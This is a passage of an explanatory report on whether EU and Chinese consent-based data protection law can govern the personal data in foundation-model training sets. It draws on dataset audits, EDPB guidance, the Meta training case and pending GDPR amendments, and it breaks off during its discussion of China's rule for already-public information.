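# Can consent-based data protection law govern the training data of foundation models?

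## What personal data do foundation models learn from?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains on a very large and mixed collection of text, images or other material and then adapts to many tasks. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and image models power generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. People wrote or photographed most of the training material, and much of it contains information about people, including their names, faces, jobs, opinions and illnesses. Data protection law sets out what organisations may do with such information and gives consent a prominent place. People can consent only if someone can ask them, so it matters who the people in a training set are and whether the developer can reach them.

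### From a web page to a model

Suppose a woman posts on a public internet forum for carers. She names her brother and says that he is 41, lives in a small town and has just learned that he has multiple sclerosis. She asks how other families coped. Her brother does not use the forum and does not know about the post.

The post can reach a model through web scraping, the automated copying of publicly accessible pages in bulk. According to the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), scrapers commonly target forums, social media and personal blogs, often without the knowledge of the people concerned. The EDPB, the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, took comments on the draft guidelines until 30 October 2026.

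Some developers scrape the web themselves. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, runs a crawler that does not access password-protected pages and obeys robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner does not want crawled. Developers also use existing copies of the web, mainly the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit. Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig list Common Crawl among the sources of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, along with English-language Wikipedia and collections of books. A developer that downloads an archive does not even visit the forum, let alone have contact with the sister or the brother.

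Developers then filter the data they collect. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done for CommonPool, an open collection of captioned web images released in 2023. The curators extracted image addresses and captions from Common Crawl's snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and downloaded 16.8 billion images. After filtering for sexual and toxic content and checking for duplicates, they had 12.8 billion left. They published the addresses and captions but not the images, so everyone who uses CommonPool has to scrape the images from the web again.

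Every such user is therefore responsible for respecting each website's terms, as Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) note in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*. In the part of CommonPool they examined, 60% of the samples from the fifty largest source domains came from sites whose terms forbid scraping. But those terms express the website owners' wishes, and the people in the pictures may never have seen them.

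Text goes through similar cleaning. Four Canadian privacy regulators investigated how OpenAI built GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI said it removed duplicates, content that broke its policies, and a few categories of website, such as pornographic and dark-web sites. The carers' post fits none of these descriptions, so it would stay in the training data.

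In pre-training, the first and by far the largest training run, a language model learns from the cleaned text to predict the next word or part of a word. The Canadian regulators found that more than 99% of the pre-training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from crawling publicly accessible sources, and the rest from licensed datasets. The crawled sources included discussion forums and social media, which contained information about people's health conditions and political views, as well as false statements about others.

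Fine-tuning follows, in smaller training runs that shape how the model behaves, for instance in conversation. Here the developer deals directly with some of the people whose data it uses. It hires trainers to write and rate answers, and it reuses feedback data, meaning users' conversations, ratings, corrections and edits. For the models that the Canadians examined, OpenAI detached conversations from user accounts and used a third-party tool to remove certain identifying details. Anthropic lists among its sources conversations that users have opted in to share, those they send as feedback, and those it has flagged for breaking its usage policy. If the sister asks a chatbot about her brother's medication and her conversation is used in fine-tuning, he enters the training data a second time, again without knowing.

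The mix of training data has widened since GPT-4, but the categories have stayed much the same. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and computer-generated synthetic data. The trade publication PYMNTS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge in their California disclosures that their training data may include personal information. Anthropic calls its presence incidental, which fairly describes the company's aim but tells a person little about whether details such as their illness are in the data.

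### Three groups of people

People who appear in scraped pages have no relationship with the developer. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) that many do not know they are in a training set. The developer usually has no address for them and often could not tell which of several people with the same name a page describes. Both the sister and the brother belong to this group once an outside company copies the forum.

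Account holders are in a different position when the platform that hosts their posts trains a model on those posts. If the forum's owner did this, it would have the sister's email address and her acceptance of its terms, and it could show her a notice before training began. The EDPB's draft guidelines cover only data from outside the organisation, so they do not address this case, but they state that data protection law still applies to it.

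Chatbot users also deal with the developer directly, usually through an account with settings. They give the developer private conversations, which may include things they would never post online.

The brother has no account in any of these cases. Platforms and chatbots hold a good deal of information about people their users mention, but a company's relationship with a user does not give it a relationship with those people.

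### The legal terms, applied to the forum post

Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The term in Chinese and United States laws is "personal information". The brother's name identifies him here, but his age, town and diagnosis might identify him without it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data even when anyone can read it online.

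The controller (called the "handler" in Chinese law) is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it bears most of the legal duties. One post can have several controllers. *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains how the regulators assign this role. If a scraper merely follows the developer's documented instructions, the developer alone is the controller. If the two agree on what to collect, they are joint controllers. If the developer uses a ready-made dataset, the developer and the dataset's maker are each responsible for their own use of the data, so the developer cannot shift its responsibility to the maker.

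Under the GDPR, a controller needs one of six lawful bases to use personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. Private companies that scrape data often choose legitimate interest, which allows use without consent if the use is necessary for a legitimate aim and the person's interests do not override that aim (the balancing test).

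Consent is a person's free, specific and informed agreement, which they give by a positive act and can later withdraw. When the sister ticked a box to join the forum, she may have agreed to something on her own behalf, but she could not agree for her brother.

Opt-in consent requires a person to agree before their data is used, while opt-out allows the use until they object. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) is an opt-out dataset of 93,695 records built from usage reports that a web-extraction tool sent by default. Users could switch the reporting off, but nobody asked them to agree to publication, and the paper rates this below opt-in consent. An automated scan flagged people's names in 43.3% of the records, mostly names and business details from public web pages, and the people named had no way to switch the reporting off.

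Sensitive data is data in categories with stricter rules, such as health, religion or biometrics. The GDPR calls these "special categories" and forbids their use unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has manifestly made public. It would not cover the forum post, because the sister, not the brother, published his diagnosis.

Under purpose limitation, an organisation may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. The forum collected the post so that carers could advise each other. Every controller in the chain has to consider whether training a commercial model is compatible with that purpose.

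### What auditors found in real training sets

Developers of commercial models often do not disclose their training data, so auditors work mainly on open datasets. In the largest recent audit, Hong and colleagues downloaded the small version of CommonPool in April 2025 with the standard settings. This version contains 12.8 million samples, a random one-thousandth of the full dataset. About a fifth of the image links no longer worked. The researchers used software to search the captions, and the text it could read inside the images, for names, numbers and keywords, then inspected the flagged material by eye.

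Their most careful count is of résumés. A keyword search produced 3,634 images, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The researchers matched 168 of these on at least three details to a LinkedIn profile, news report or similar page. Extrapolating to the full collection gives between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of traceable people, at 95% confidence. The real number is probably higher, since the search used English keywords and the count excluded people without a public profile. Most of the 168 résumés listed contact details, and some listed religion, disability or a criminal record. Several also included other people's data, such as referees' phone numbers, a father's name and children's dates of birth.

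The same sample included images of credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and children's birth certificates. One photograph showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition. Most of the résumés that an internet archive could date were online before 2022, when few people could have expected an image generator to learn from them.

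CommonPool's curators intended it for research, and it is unclear which commercial models were trained on it. But it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, an earlier collection from the same archive. The developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen trained their models on parts of LAION-5B.

Two audits in 2026 looked specifically for health information. In *Privacy in Image Datasets*, Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for pregnancy ultrasounds in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images. They trained a classifier to recognise these images and ran it over the whole set, which left 833 distinct images after they removed duplicates and false hits. Their software reported a name, place, date or phone number in 191 of them, or 22.9%. This figure is rough. It includes images in which the software found only a date, the most common type of detection. When the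 researchers checked 200 images by hand, 30% to 50% of the software's detections were wrong, depending on the type. The software also missed many details, including about two thirds of the names.

The audit closest to the carers' post is Japanese. In *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026), Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara sampled 2.61 million Japanese texts that came from Common Crawl. A name-recognition program found people's names in 1.06 million. Two small language models screened those texts for sensitive facts about the person, and a larger one checked the 2,373 that both had flagged. After some corrections by hand, 1,216 texts remained. Medical history was the largest category, with 377, followed by disability with 316. (The total includes 65 texts on sexual orientation or gender identity, which the Japanese legal list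 of sensitive information omits.)

That is about one text in 2,150. At the same rate, a corpus of 184 million texts, the size for which Minamoto and colleagues estimated processing times, would contain about 86,000 such texts. The method undercounts, because both small models had to agree and the search skipped anyone identifiable only by something other than a name.

Older research collections also contain personal data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found sensitive personal data in 15,956 (4.0%) of 400,000 document images, a set that includes invoices and employment forms. The data included 2,342 US Social Security numbers.

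### What the filters caught and missed

CommonPool's main privacy measure was a face detector. The download script blurs the faces it marked, unless the user turns blurring off. Hong and colleagues compared it with a commercial detector from Amazon on 100,000 random samples. CommonPool's detector had marked faces in about 25,000 of them. Amazon's found faces in another 1,445, and the researchers confirmed that 854 of these showed real people. CommonPool's detector caught most faces, but it missed some in just under 1% of all the sampled images. At that rate, it would have missed faces in at least 100 million images across the full collection. Most of the missed faces are tiny and hard to recognise, though the researchers also found many clear ones.

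Text filters mostly look for identifiers. *The German Commons* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed German text, replaced email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, card and bank account numbers and web addresses with placeholders, but not names or medical facts. Pattern matching works on strings with a fixed format, which names lack. In a small test on a sample résumé task, *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) found that pattern matching alone missed every name it had not been given in advance. Adding name-recognition software raised detection to 100% in that test. Web data is messier, and on the ultrasound pictures, where software first had to read blurred or handwritten text, Lohanimit and colleagues saw a name recogniser miss "Jessica".

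Sensitive facts are harder to filter than names. Under the Japanese definition, for example, a text about an illness counts as sensitive only if the illness belongs to an identifiable person, and the name and the illness often appear far apart in the text. Minamoto and colleagues built classifiers to find such texts. Reviewers judged that fewer than half of the texts flagged by the best specialised model contained sensitive information about an identifiable person. Nearly all the others were merely about illness, disability or crime. For a general language model, the share was around 70%, but running one over an entire corpus takes a lot of computation. Even the specialised model would have needed more than a month on eight graphics processors to get through 184 million texts.

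Some developers do not try to filter personal data out of their training text. *Where Does the Signal Live?*, a 2026 paper on training a medical language model from public web text, acknowledges that the pages may contain health information about individuals but leaves the raw data unchanged on the grounds that the material was already public. Other developers filter more than they used to. OpenAI reports in its public summary for GPT-5.2 that it uses advanced filtering to reduce personal information in the training data.

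A typical text filter would delete the sister's email address from the carers' post and might delete her brother's name, but it would leave his age, town and diagnosis. *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) notes that posts about mental health can be private even without explicit identifiers. The details left in the post matter more because models of every size can repeat personal information from their training data, as *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it also had measures to keep private information out of ChatGPT's answers. The regulators found that these measures covered a narrower range of information than Canadian law, which also covers opinions and rumours about a person.

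## Does European law require consent for training?

European law does not require consent for training if the developer can rely on another of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. The EDPB noted in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) that the GDPR does not rank the six. It wrote the opinion at the Irish regulator's request, to guide the national authorities that enforce data protection law. Its draft guidelines on web scraping, adopted on 7 July 2026, apply the same reasoning to scraped data. The guidelines are not yet final, so details may change.

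### Why developers choose legitimate interest

The EDPB concludes in the draft guidelines that consent would most probably not work for web scraping, because a developer could not find and ask everyone who appears on the pages beforehand. Someone who posts on an open page has not consented to scraping for a particular purpose, and the absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent either.

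Once someone withdraws consent, the controller has to stop using their data. A developer cannot easily remove one person's data from a finished model. If it relied on consent, any person in the training set could create this problem by withdrawing.

Apart from legitimate interest, the remaining legal bases rarely fit. The brother has no contract with the developer. No statute requires a company to train a chatbot, training one isn't necessary to protect anyone's life, and private companies seldom carry out public tasks.

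A developer relying on legitimate interest has to satisfy three conditions (a legitimate interest, necessity and the balancing test) and document its reasoning. The company makes the first assessment, which a regulator or court may or may not check later, whereas consent lets the person decide whether the use goes ahead.

### Interest and necessity

Any serious AI company can easily meet the interest condition. The EDPB requires an interest that is lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative, and it gives developing a conversational agent as an example that may qualify. Developers often do not know in advance what people will use a general-purpose model for. In that case, the EDPB recommends describing the aim of the development, including whether it is commercial or scientific and whether the model is for internal or external use.

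Necessity is harder, at least on paper. The developer has to show that using the data will achieve its aim and that no less intrusive way would do so. If it could reach the aim with a model trained without personal data, the EDPB considers the use of personal data unnecessary. The amount also matters. In the draft guidelines, the EDPB warns that a developer may have to narrow its collection criteria instead of scraping a wide part of the internet, and it names synthetic and pseudonymised data as possible alternatives. (Pseudonymised data is data in which codes or invented names replace the real ones, so that only someone with extra information can tell who the people are.)

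The EDPB asks whether a less intrusive method would be equally effective. But a footnote in its 2024 opinion quotes a different standard, from a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign residents. In that case Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, argued that an alternative need not be the most effective one, as long as it works adequately. The choice between these standards could decide the outcome for foundation models. A developer can often argue that more data makes a better model, so a smaller or more heavily filtered dataset will seldom be equally effective, though it might well be adequate.

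### The balancing test

The EDPB considers the interest that people in the data have in controlling information about themselves. It also considers their freedom of expression, because people who expect scraping may censor themselves. It adds that a model connected to web search might help identify someone who had posted anonymously. A supervisory authority may also consider a model's benefits to people, such as better access to healthcare or education.

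How heavily the person's interests weigh depends on what the data reveals, how the developer obtained it and what could happen as a result. Financial and location data weigh heavily even though they are not special categories, and so do data about children. The EDPB also considers the scale of the collection, and warns that indiscriminate scraping without adequate safeguards can have a significant impact on individuals.

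People's reasonable expectations play a large part. A developer cannot create them just by mentioning AI training in its privacy policy. The draft guidelines give two content-sharing platforms as examples. One is freely accessible, does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen, so they can reasonably expect developers to use their posts. The other blocks scrapers with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep automated programs out) and states that it does not allow the use of its users' data for AI, so its users cannot reasonably expect such use.

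Both examples concern people who upload their own data, but the brother uploaded nothing. The forum may have told its users about scraping, but it did not tell him, and the EDPB's list of relevant factors includes whether people know that their data is online at all. The developer would probably lose if it weighed his case separately, but it weighs the collection as a whole.

A developer that finds the balance tipping against it may add safeguards. These have to go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB's suggestions include:

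- a waiting period between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people have time to exercise their rights
- replacing names and email addresses with invented ones
- leaving out pages that only logged-in users can see, and sites whose subject matter is especially sensitive
- an opt-out that people can use before training without giving a reason
- a way for people to report that a model has repeated their data

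France's regulator, the CNIL, took a similar position in June 2025, a year before the EDPB's draft. In its guidance, it accepts legitimate interest as a basis for developing AI systems and does not treat scraping as unlawful in itself. It expects developers to set precise collection criteria in advance, delete irrelevant data and avoid sites that use robots.txt or CAPTCHAs against scraping. It also recommends further safeguards, such as publishing a list of the scraped sites.

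The draft guidelines describe one developer that fails the test and one that generally passes. The first collects voice recordings from the web to build a voice generator and does nothing to protect the data or prevent misuse. The second builds a text model using only freely accessible sources in which the people concerned have manifestly made the content public themselves. It also leaves out copyright material whose owners object, limits memorisation, restricts harmful output, lists its sources and helps people exercise their rights.

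Few real training sets fit that second description, mainly because of the word "themselves". Web pages are full of information that people posted about someone else, as the audits of résumés, hospital photographs and ultrasound pictures found. Developers could exclude this material only if they could recognise it. The EDPB does not rule out legitimate interest as a basis for broader collection, but its example gives developers little support for relying on it.

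### Purpose, notice and the right to object

The developer has other duties whichever lawful basis it uses. Purpose limitation requires it to specify what it wants the data for. The EDPB tells supervisory authorities to expect some detail even at an early stage, such as the type of model, its expected functions and whether the company plans to sell it. Purpose limitation restrains a general-purpose model less than a narrow one, since the stated purpose covers almost anything the model might later do. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists factors for judging whether training is compatible with the purpose of the original collection, such as the link between the two purposes, the context of collection and the consequences for people. The EDPB's opinion did not assess compatibility in detail and left the question to the national authorities.

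Article 14 of the GDPR requires an organisation that obtains someone's personal data from a source other than that person to inform them, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB's test compares the effort of informing people with the effect on them of not being told. It takes into account the whole dataset, including how many people are in it and how old the data is.

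Two examples in the draft show when a developer might have to inform people individually. In the first, a developer collects social media pages and forum discussions going back twenty years. They contain no direct identifiers, and the developer cannot contact the thousands or millions of people involved. It may publish a notice on its own website instead, provided that it takes other measures, such as excluding pages that identify people directly. In the second, a developer scrapes the past two years of data from a closed group of 5,000 members, including their full names and email addresses. It has to inform each of them.

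The EDPB also warns that controllers should not routinely rely on the exception unless they work on archives, research or statistics. Yet a developer that scrapes the open web will nearly always be in the first company's position, apart from one condition, because the pages it scrapes often identify people directly. The carers' post names the brother, so under the EDPB's example the developer should have left it out.

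A public notice helps only those who read it. The EDPB wants the notice to state the categories of data, the lawful basis and the sources, and to list the sites as completely as possible. The EDPB also recommends a searchable list of web addresses. The sister could then look up the forum, but her brother would first need to suspect that someone had written about him there.

The right to object in Article 21 applies whenever a controller relies on legitimate interest. It is narrower than an opt-out because the person must give grounds that relate to their particular situation, and the controller may continue if it demonstrates compelling reasons that override the person's interests. The unconditional opt-out among the EDPB's safeguards goes further than the law requires, so offering one counts somewhat in a developer's favor in the balancing test.

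Timing limits both, because objecting before training can keep a person's data out of the model, but removing the data afterwards is difficult. The EDPB also proposes opt-out lists, on which people give details that identify them on particular websites so that a scraper can skip their data. This could work for the sister, who can give her username, but not for the brother, who has none. If the developer searched for his name instead, it would risk excluding the data of everyone else who shares it.

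### Sensitive data

A developer who relies on legitimate interest to train on special categories of data, such as health data, also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR, none of which resembles legitimate interest. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers data that a person has manifestly made public, and the Court of Justice applies it only if the person intended, by a clear affirmative act, to make the data accessible to the general public.

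A strict reading of the prohibition could stop web-scale training altogether. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) concerned Meta's collection of data on its users' activity elsewhere on the web. The Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. The Japanese audit suggests that any large crawl contains many sensitive items.

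The EDPB looks to an older case for a way to limit the prohibition on processing sensitive data. In *GC and Others* (2019), several people had asked Google to remove search results that linked to sensitive information about them. The Court held that the prohibition applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine's duty arises when a person asks it to remove a result, so it does not have to check every page before indexing it.

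In the draft guidelines, the EDPB accepts that this reasoning can be relevant to scraping for AI, under four conditions. The developer's activity must be similar to a search engine's in relevant ways. The sensitive data must be incidental, meaning that the developer did not want it and took measures to avoid collecting it. It must be difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether the scraped data includes sensitive data. The developer must also take measures to prevent the sensitive data from spreading.

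Those measures cover the model's whole life. Before scraping, the developer should filter out sensitive data and exclude sites that by their nature contain it. Afterwards, it should delete any sensitive data it finds, including on request if the person plausibly indicates that the data is sensitive. It should then test whether such data can be extracted from the model, filter the model's answers and keep monitoring them. The EDPB says this reading applies case by case and rejects any general exemption for AI developers.

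The comparison with a search engine is open to doubt, and the draft gives no criteria for judging how similar the two must be. A search engine can drop its link to a page that someone else hosts when a person complains, but a language model absorbs the text and may repeat it without a source, so its developer has no link to drop. People in the search engine cases also knew there was something to remove because they could search for their own names, whereas the brother would have to ask a chatbot the right question and get a correct answer to find out.

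The deletion duty also raises a practical problem, because software that looks for sensitive information is slow and often wrong, as the Japanese study found. If developers must delete only what they find, a developer whose software misses sensitive information can still comply. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the draft, credits the EDPB with admitting that controllers may not know what they have collected and that models cannot easily unlearn it, but objects that its requirements do not always reflect those admissions.

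### A test case: Meta's public posts

Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts for training is a useful case because Meta could have asked for consent. Unlike a scraper, it already holds the posts, knows the account holders and can message them.

In spring 2024 Meta told European users that it would train AI models on their public posts from 26 June, citing legitimate interest as its legal basis. Users could object through a form. The privacy group noyb, led by Max Schrems, filed complaints in eleven countries. In June Meta agreed to pause the plan at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU. The commission then asked the EDPB for general guidance, which the EDPB issued as its 2024 opinion.

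In April 2025, Meta announced a revised plan to use public posts and comments by adults, along with their conversations with its AI assistant, but not private messages. It notified users in the apps and by email, simplified the objection form, and said it would honour every objection. The Irish commission did not try to stop the plan, but asked Meta to report later on how well the safeguards worked.

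On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an injunction sought by the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state (case 15 UKl 2/25). The court accepted the development of AI as a legitimate interest. On necessity, it found that training requires large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full, and that no equally effective and less intrusive method was available. This test of necessity is the more lenient of the two standards described above.

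The court then weighed the interests and sided with Meta for several reasons. The posts were already public, and search engines could find them. Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses from the data. Users knew about the plan and could avoid it by objecting or making their posts private. The court acknowledged that the data would cover a great many people, including children and others who had not posted it themselves, and would contain sensitive details. But it judged that Meta's measures reduced the intrusion enough.

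The court held that users who publish sensitive data about themselves on a public profile have manifestly made it public. For sensitive data about other people, it drew on *GC and Others* and held that the prohibition on processing takes effect only when the person concerned asks Meta to remove the data. On this reading, Meta could train on a user's public Facebook post about his brother's multiple sclerosis until the brother asked Meta to remove it.

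This is the most vulnerable part of the judgment. It is hard to reconcile with the 2023 ruling that one sensitive item brings a whole mixed collection under the prohibition. It also requires less of Meta than the EDPB's later draft would require of scrapers, who would have to try to keep sensitive data out before anyone complains. The draft does not cover data that a company already holds, but it would be odd if a platform that can contact its users had lighter duties than a scraper that cannot.

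The right to object also protected some people better than others. A user who objected kept her own posts out of the training data, but Meta could still use a friend's public post that mentioned her.

The consumer centre had also relied on the EU's Digital Markets Act, which forbids very large platforms from combining a person's data from different services without consent. The court found that Meta was not combining data in this way, because it put posts from Facebook and Instagram into one training set without linking the data of individual users. The court acknowledged that there was little case law on the point.

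The Cologne case was a summary proceeding, in which a court decides quickly on a provisional view of the law and facts. The judgment allows no further appeal, but it does not bind a court that hears the matter in full. The Court of Justice also had no chance to rule on how *GC and Others* applies. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig rejected another application against Meta, by a Dutch foundation, because the foundation had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent, so the court did not decide whether the training was lawful. Meta had begun the training on 27 May 2025, four days after the Cologne judgment.

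### The proposed GDPR article on AI

Since late 2025 the EU has been considering whether to specify in the GDPR if AI training requires consent. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's data laws. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would have stated that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The Commission kept the balancing test and added safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

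The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their position twice. Their first compromise text kept a rule on AI. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, feared in *The Digital Omnibus* that this rule would create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. Some governments also objected. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Latvia argued that an exception for a single technology would undermine a law designed to treat all technologies alike.

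The next compromise, dated 15 April 2026, rejected the article. The news agency Agence Europe (2026) noted that this went further than the EU's data protection authorities had asked in February, when they supported the article on condition that it came with safeguards. By June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), much of what the Council had cut from the Commission's GDPR reforms had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance. Recitals are explanatory passages that influence how courts read a law but are not binding in the way its articles are.

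Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July and brought the article back. Ambassadors discussed the Irish text on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed on a revised version on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The article is now numbered 88bis.

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a proposal under which companies could develop and operate AI systems and models on the basis of legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which contains the balancing test. The Article 21 right to object and a duty to take protective measures would apply to all use of personal data for AI, whatever the lawful basis. Sensitive data could be present in training data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from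 third parties.

noyb's *AI* (2026) gives a far harsher account. The group contends that the text would make any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including chats and social media posts from decades ago, and that companies' commercial interests would generally prevail. It dismisses the references to the right to object and to protective measures, because both already apply under the GDPR.

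Cornelißen's reading fits the structure of the article better. A company that relies on Article 6(1)(f) has to accept its conditions, including that the person's interests do not override the company's. noyb is right, though, that the listed safeguards add little. They may even be weaker than the Commission's, since Article 21 allows people to object only on grounds relating to their particular situation. EDRi's worry about a presumption also has some merit. If lawmakers name AI development as a proper use of legitimate interest, a court that is unsure how to balance the interests will probably favour the developer. That would not change much for ordinary data, where regulators already accept legitimate interest in principle.

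The effect on sensitive data would be larger. At present, a developer that finds information about people's illnesses or religious beliefs in its training set has to rely on an analogy with search engines. The EDPB accepts this analogy only under conditions, and the Court of Justice has not confirmed it for AI. The new exception would give the developer a firm legal basis.

Another change, the Council's new Article 25a on pseudonymised data, could matter as much for training. The Council left the definition of personal data alone, but, as Cornelißen explains, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. Suppose the owner of the carers' forum replaced all names with codes and sold the posts to a developer. If the developer had no means of identifying the brother, it would need no lawful basis, and he would have no right to object. The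 GDPR would apply again if the developer passed the data to someone who could identify him. His age, town and diagnosis might be enough to do so.

Reports differ on whether Germany voted for the mandate. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, while noyb writes that it passed with Germany's support. Rudl's account is more specific and cites government sources on Germany's reasons. Germany wanted an impact assessment beforehand and a shorter ban on repeating cookie requests. Cornelißen adds that Germany considered the protection of trade secrets too weak. None of these objections concerns AI training, so Germany may have accepted the AI article but voted against the package, which would explain part of the disagreement.

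The mandate is only a negotiating position. The European Parliament has to adopt its own before talks can start, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and in early October *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart. Until the two institutions agree on a text, developers have to justify training under the existing GDPR.

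## Does Chinese law require consent for training?

China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, makes consent the general rule for processing personal information. It has no equivalent of the "legitimate interests" basis that European developers rely on, but it does make an exception for information that is already public. Whether a developer may scrape the Chinese web for training data depends mostly on how broadly that exception applies.

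### Consent and its exceptions

In DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), an English translation from a project at Stanford University, Article 13 lets a handler use personal information only if one of seven conditions holds:

- the person consents
- the handler needs the information for a contract with the person, or to manage staff under lawful employment rules
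- the handler needs it to meet a legal duty
- the handler needs it to respond to a public health emergency, or to protect someone's life, health or property in an emergency
- the handler uses it within a reasonable scope for news reporting or similar work in the public interest
- the person disclosed the information, or someone else lawfully disclosed it, and the handler stays within a reasonable scope
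- another law or an administrative regulation allows the use

A company that scrapes the web to train a chatbot has to rely either on consent or on the exception for disclosed information. The last item on the list also allows exceptions made by administrative regulations. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues these, so the government could exempt AI training from consent without going back to the legislature. A single ministry could not do so, because ministerial rules rank lower.

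Consent has to be voluntary, explicit and fully informed. If the handler's purpose changes, Article 14 requires it to ask again, whereas the GDPR sometimes lets a controller reuse data for a compatible purpose. Under Article 23, a handler also needs separate consent (consent for one particular use, asked for on its own) before it passes personal information to another handler. If the carers' forum admitted only members, its owner would have to ask the people in the posts, including the brother, before selling the posts to a developer.

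People can withdraw consent at any time. Under Article 15, withdrawal does not make the handler's earlier processing unlawful, so a training run that relied on consent before it was withdrawn would stay lawful.

### Information that is already public

Under the terms of the exception in Article 27, a handler may use disclosed information within a reasonable scope unless the person clearly refuses. The handler still needs consent if the use has a major influence on the person's rights and interests. The law defines neither "reasonable scope" nor "major influence". The English text in the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) is no more precise, allowing a handler to "reasonably process" such information.

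The exception for public information predates the PIPL. In an article on reasonable use, *论我国民法典中的个人信息合理使用制度* (2020), Cheng Xiao of Tsinghua University traces it to the Civil Code of 2020, whose Article 1036 protects people from liability if they reasonably handle information that is already lawfully public. The drafters of the PIPL then widened the exception. Duan, Cai and colleagues (2021), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, noted in *聚光灯下的新篇章* that the final text relaxed the limits on public information compared with the second draft.

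According to Liu Xiaochun (2022), in *已公开个人信息保护和利用的规则建构*, Chinese law differs from European and American law by treating disclosed information as a separate category, for which the person's right to decide is reduced to an opt-out. On paper this opt-out is stronger than the GDPR's right to object, because the person doesn't have to give reasons and Article 27 does not let the handler continue by citing compelling reasons of its own. But, like the right to object, it helps only people who know about the use.

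The sister's details about herself fall within the exception because she posted them on an open page, but her brother's case is different. The legal scholar Ning Yuan distinguishes two kinds of lawful disclosure in *“个人信息已公开”作为合法处理事由的法理基础和规则适用* (2022). In the first, people disclose information voluntarily, by an express statement or a separate act of publication, and the law presumes that they consent to its reuse. In the second, a statute compels disclosure, and any reuse has to serve the same purpose as the compelled disclosure. The brother did not publish his diagnosis and no statute required its publication, so on Ning's account a developer would need his consent, although the page would not show that consent was needed.

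Much of the personal information on the Chinese web was disclosed under compulsion. Wang Huawei (2022), in *已公开个人信息的刑法保护*, points to the public register of companies, which began in 2014, and to China Judgments Online, where the courts had posted more than a hundred million documents. The company officers and litigants whose details appear in these sources had little choice about their publication.

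Chinese courts have dealt for years with the reuse of personal information that is already public. Liu found that by 2022 they had decided a considerable number of cases, typically about government records and search engines, but had not agreed on how to apply the rules and had yet to interpret the PIPL's wording. Criminal courts face the same problem, because selling or supplying personal information can be a crime. Under one approach that Wang Huawei describes, anyone who passes on public information needs a second authorisation from the person it concerns. He considers this too harsh, and it does not explain why collecting the information should be lawful when passing it on is criminal. He also rejects a test based on the purpose of the original disclosure, because judges would find that purpose hard to establish. He would ask instead whether the information was generally accessible to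 anyone. Under that test, scraping open pages would not be a crime, though the PIPL might still forbid it.

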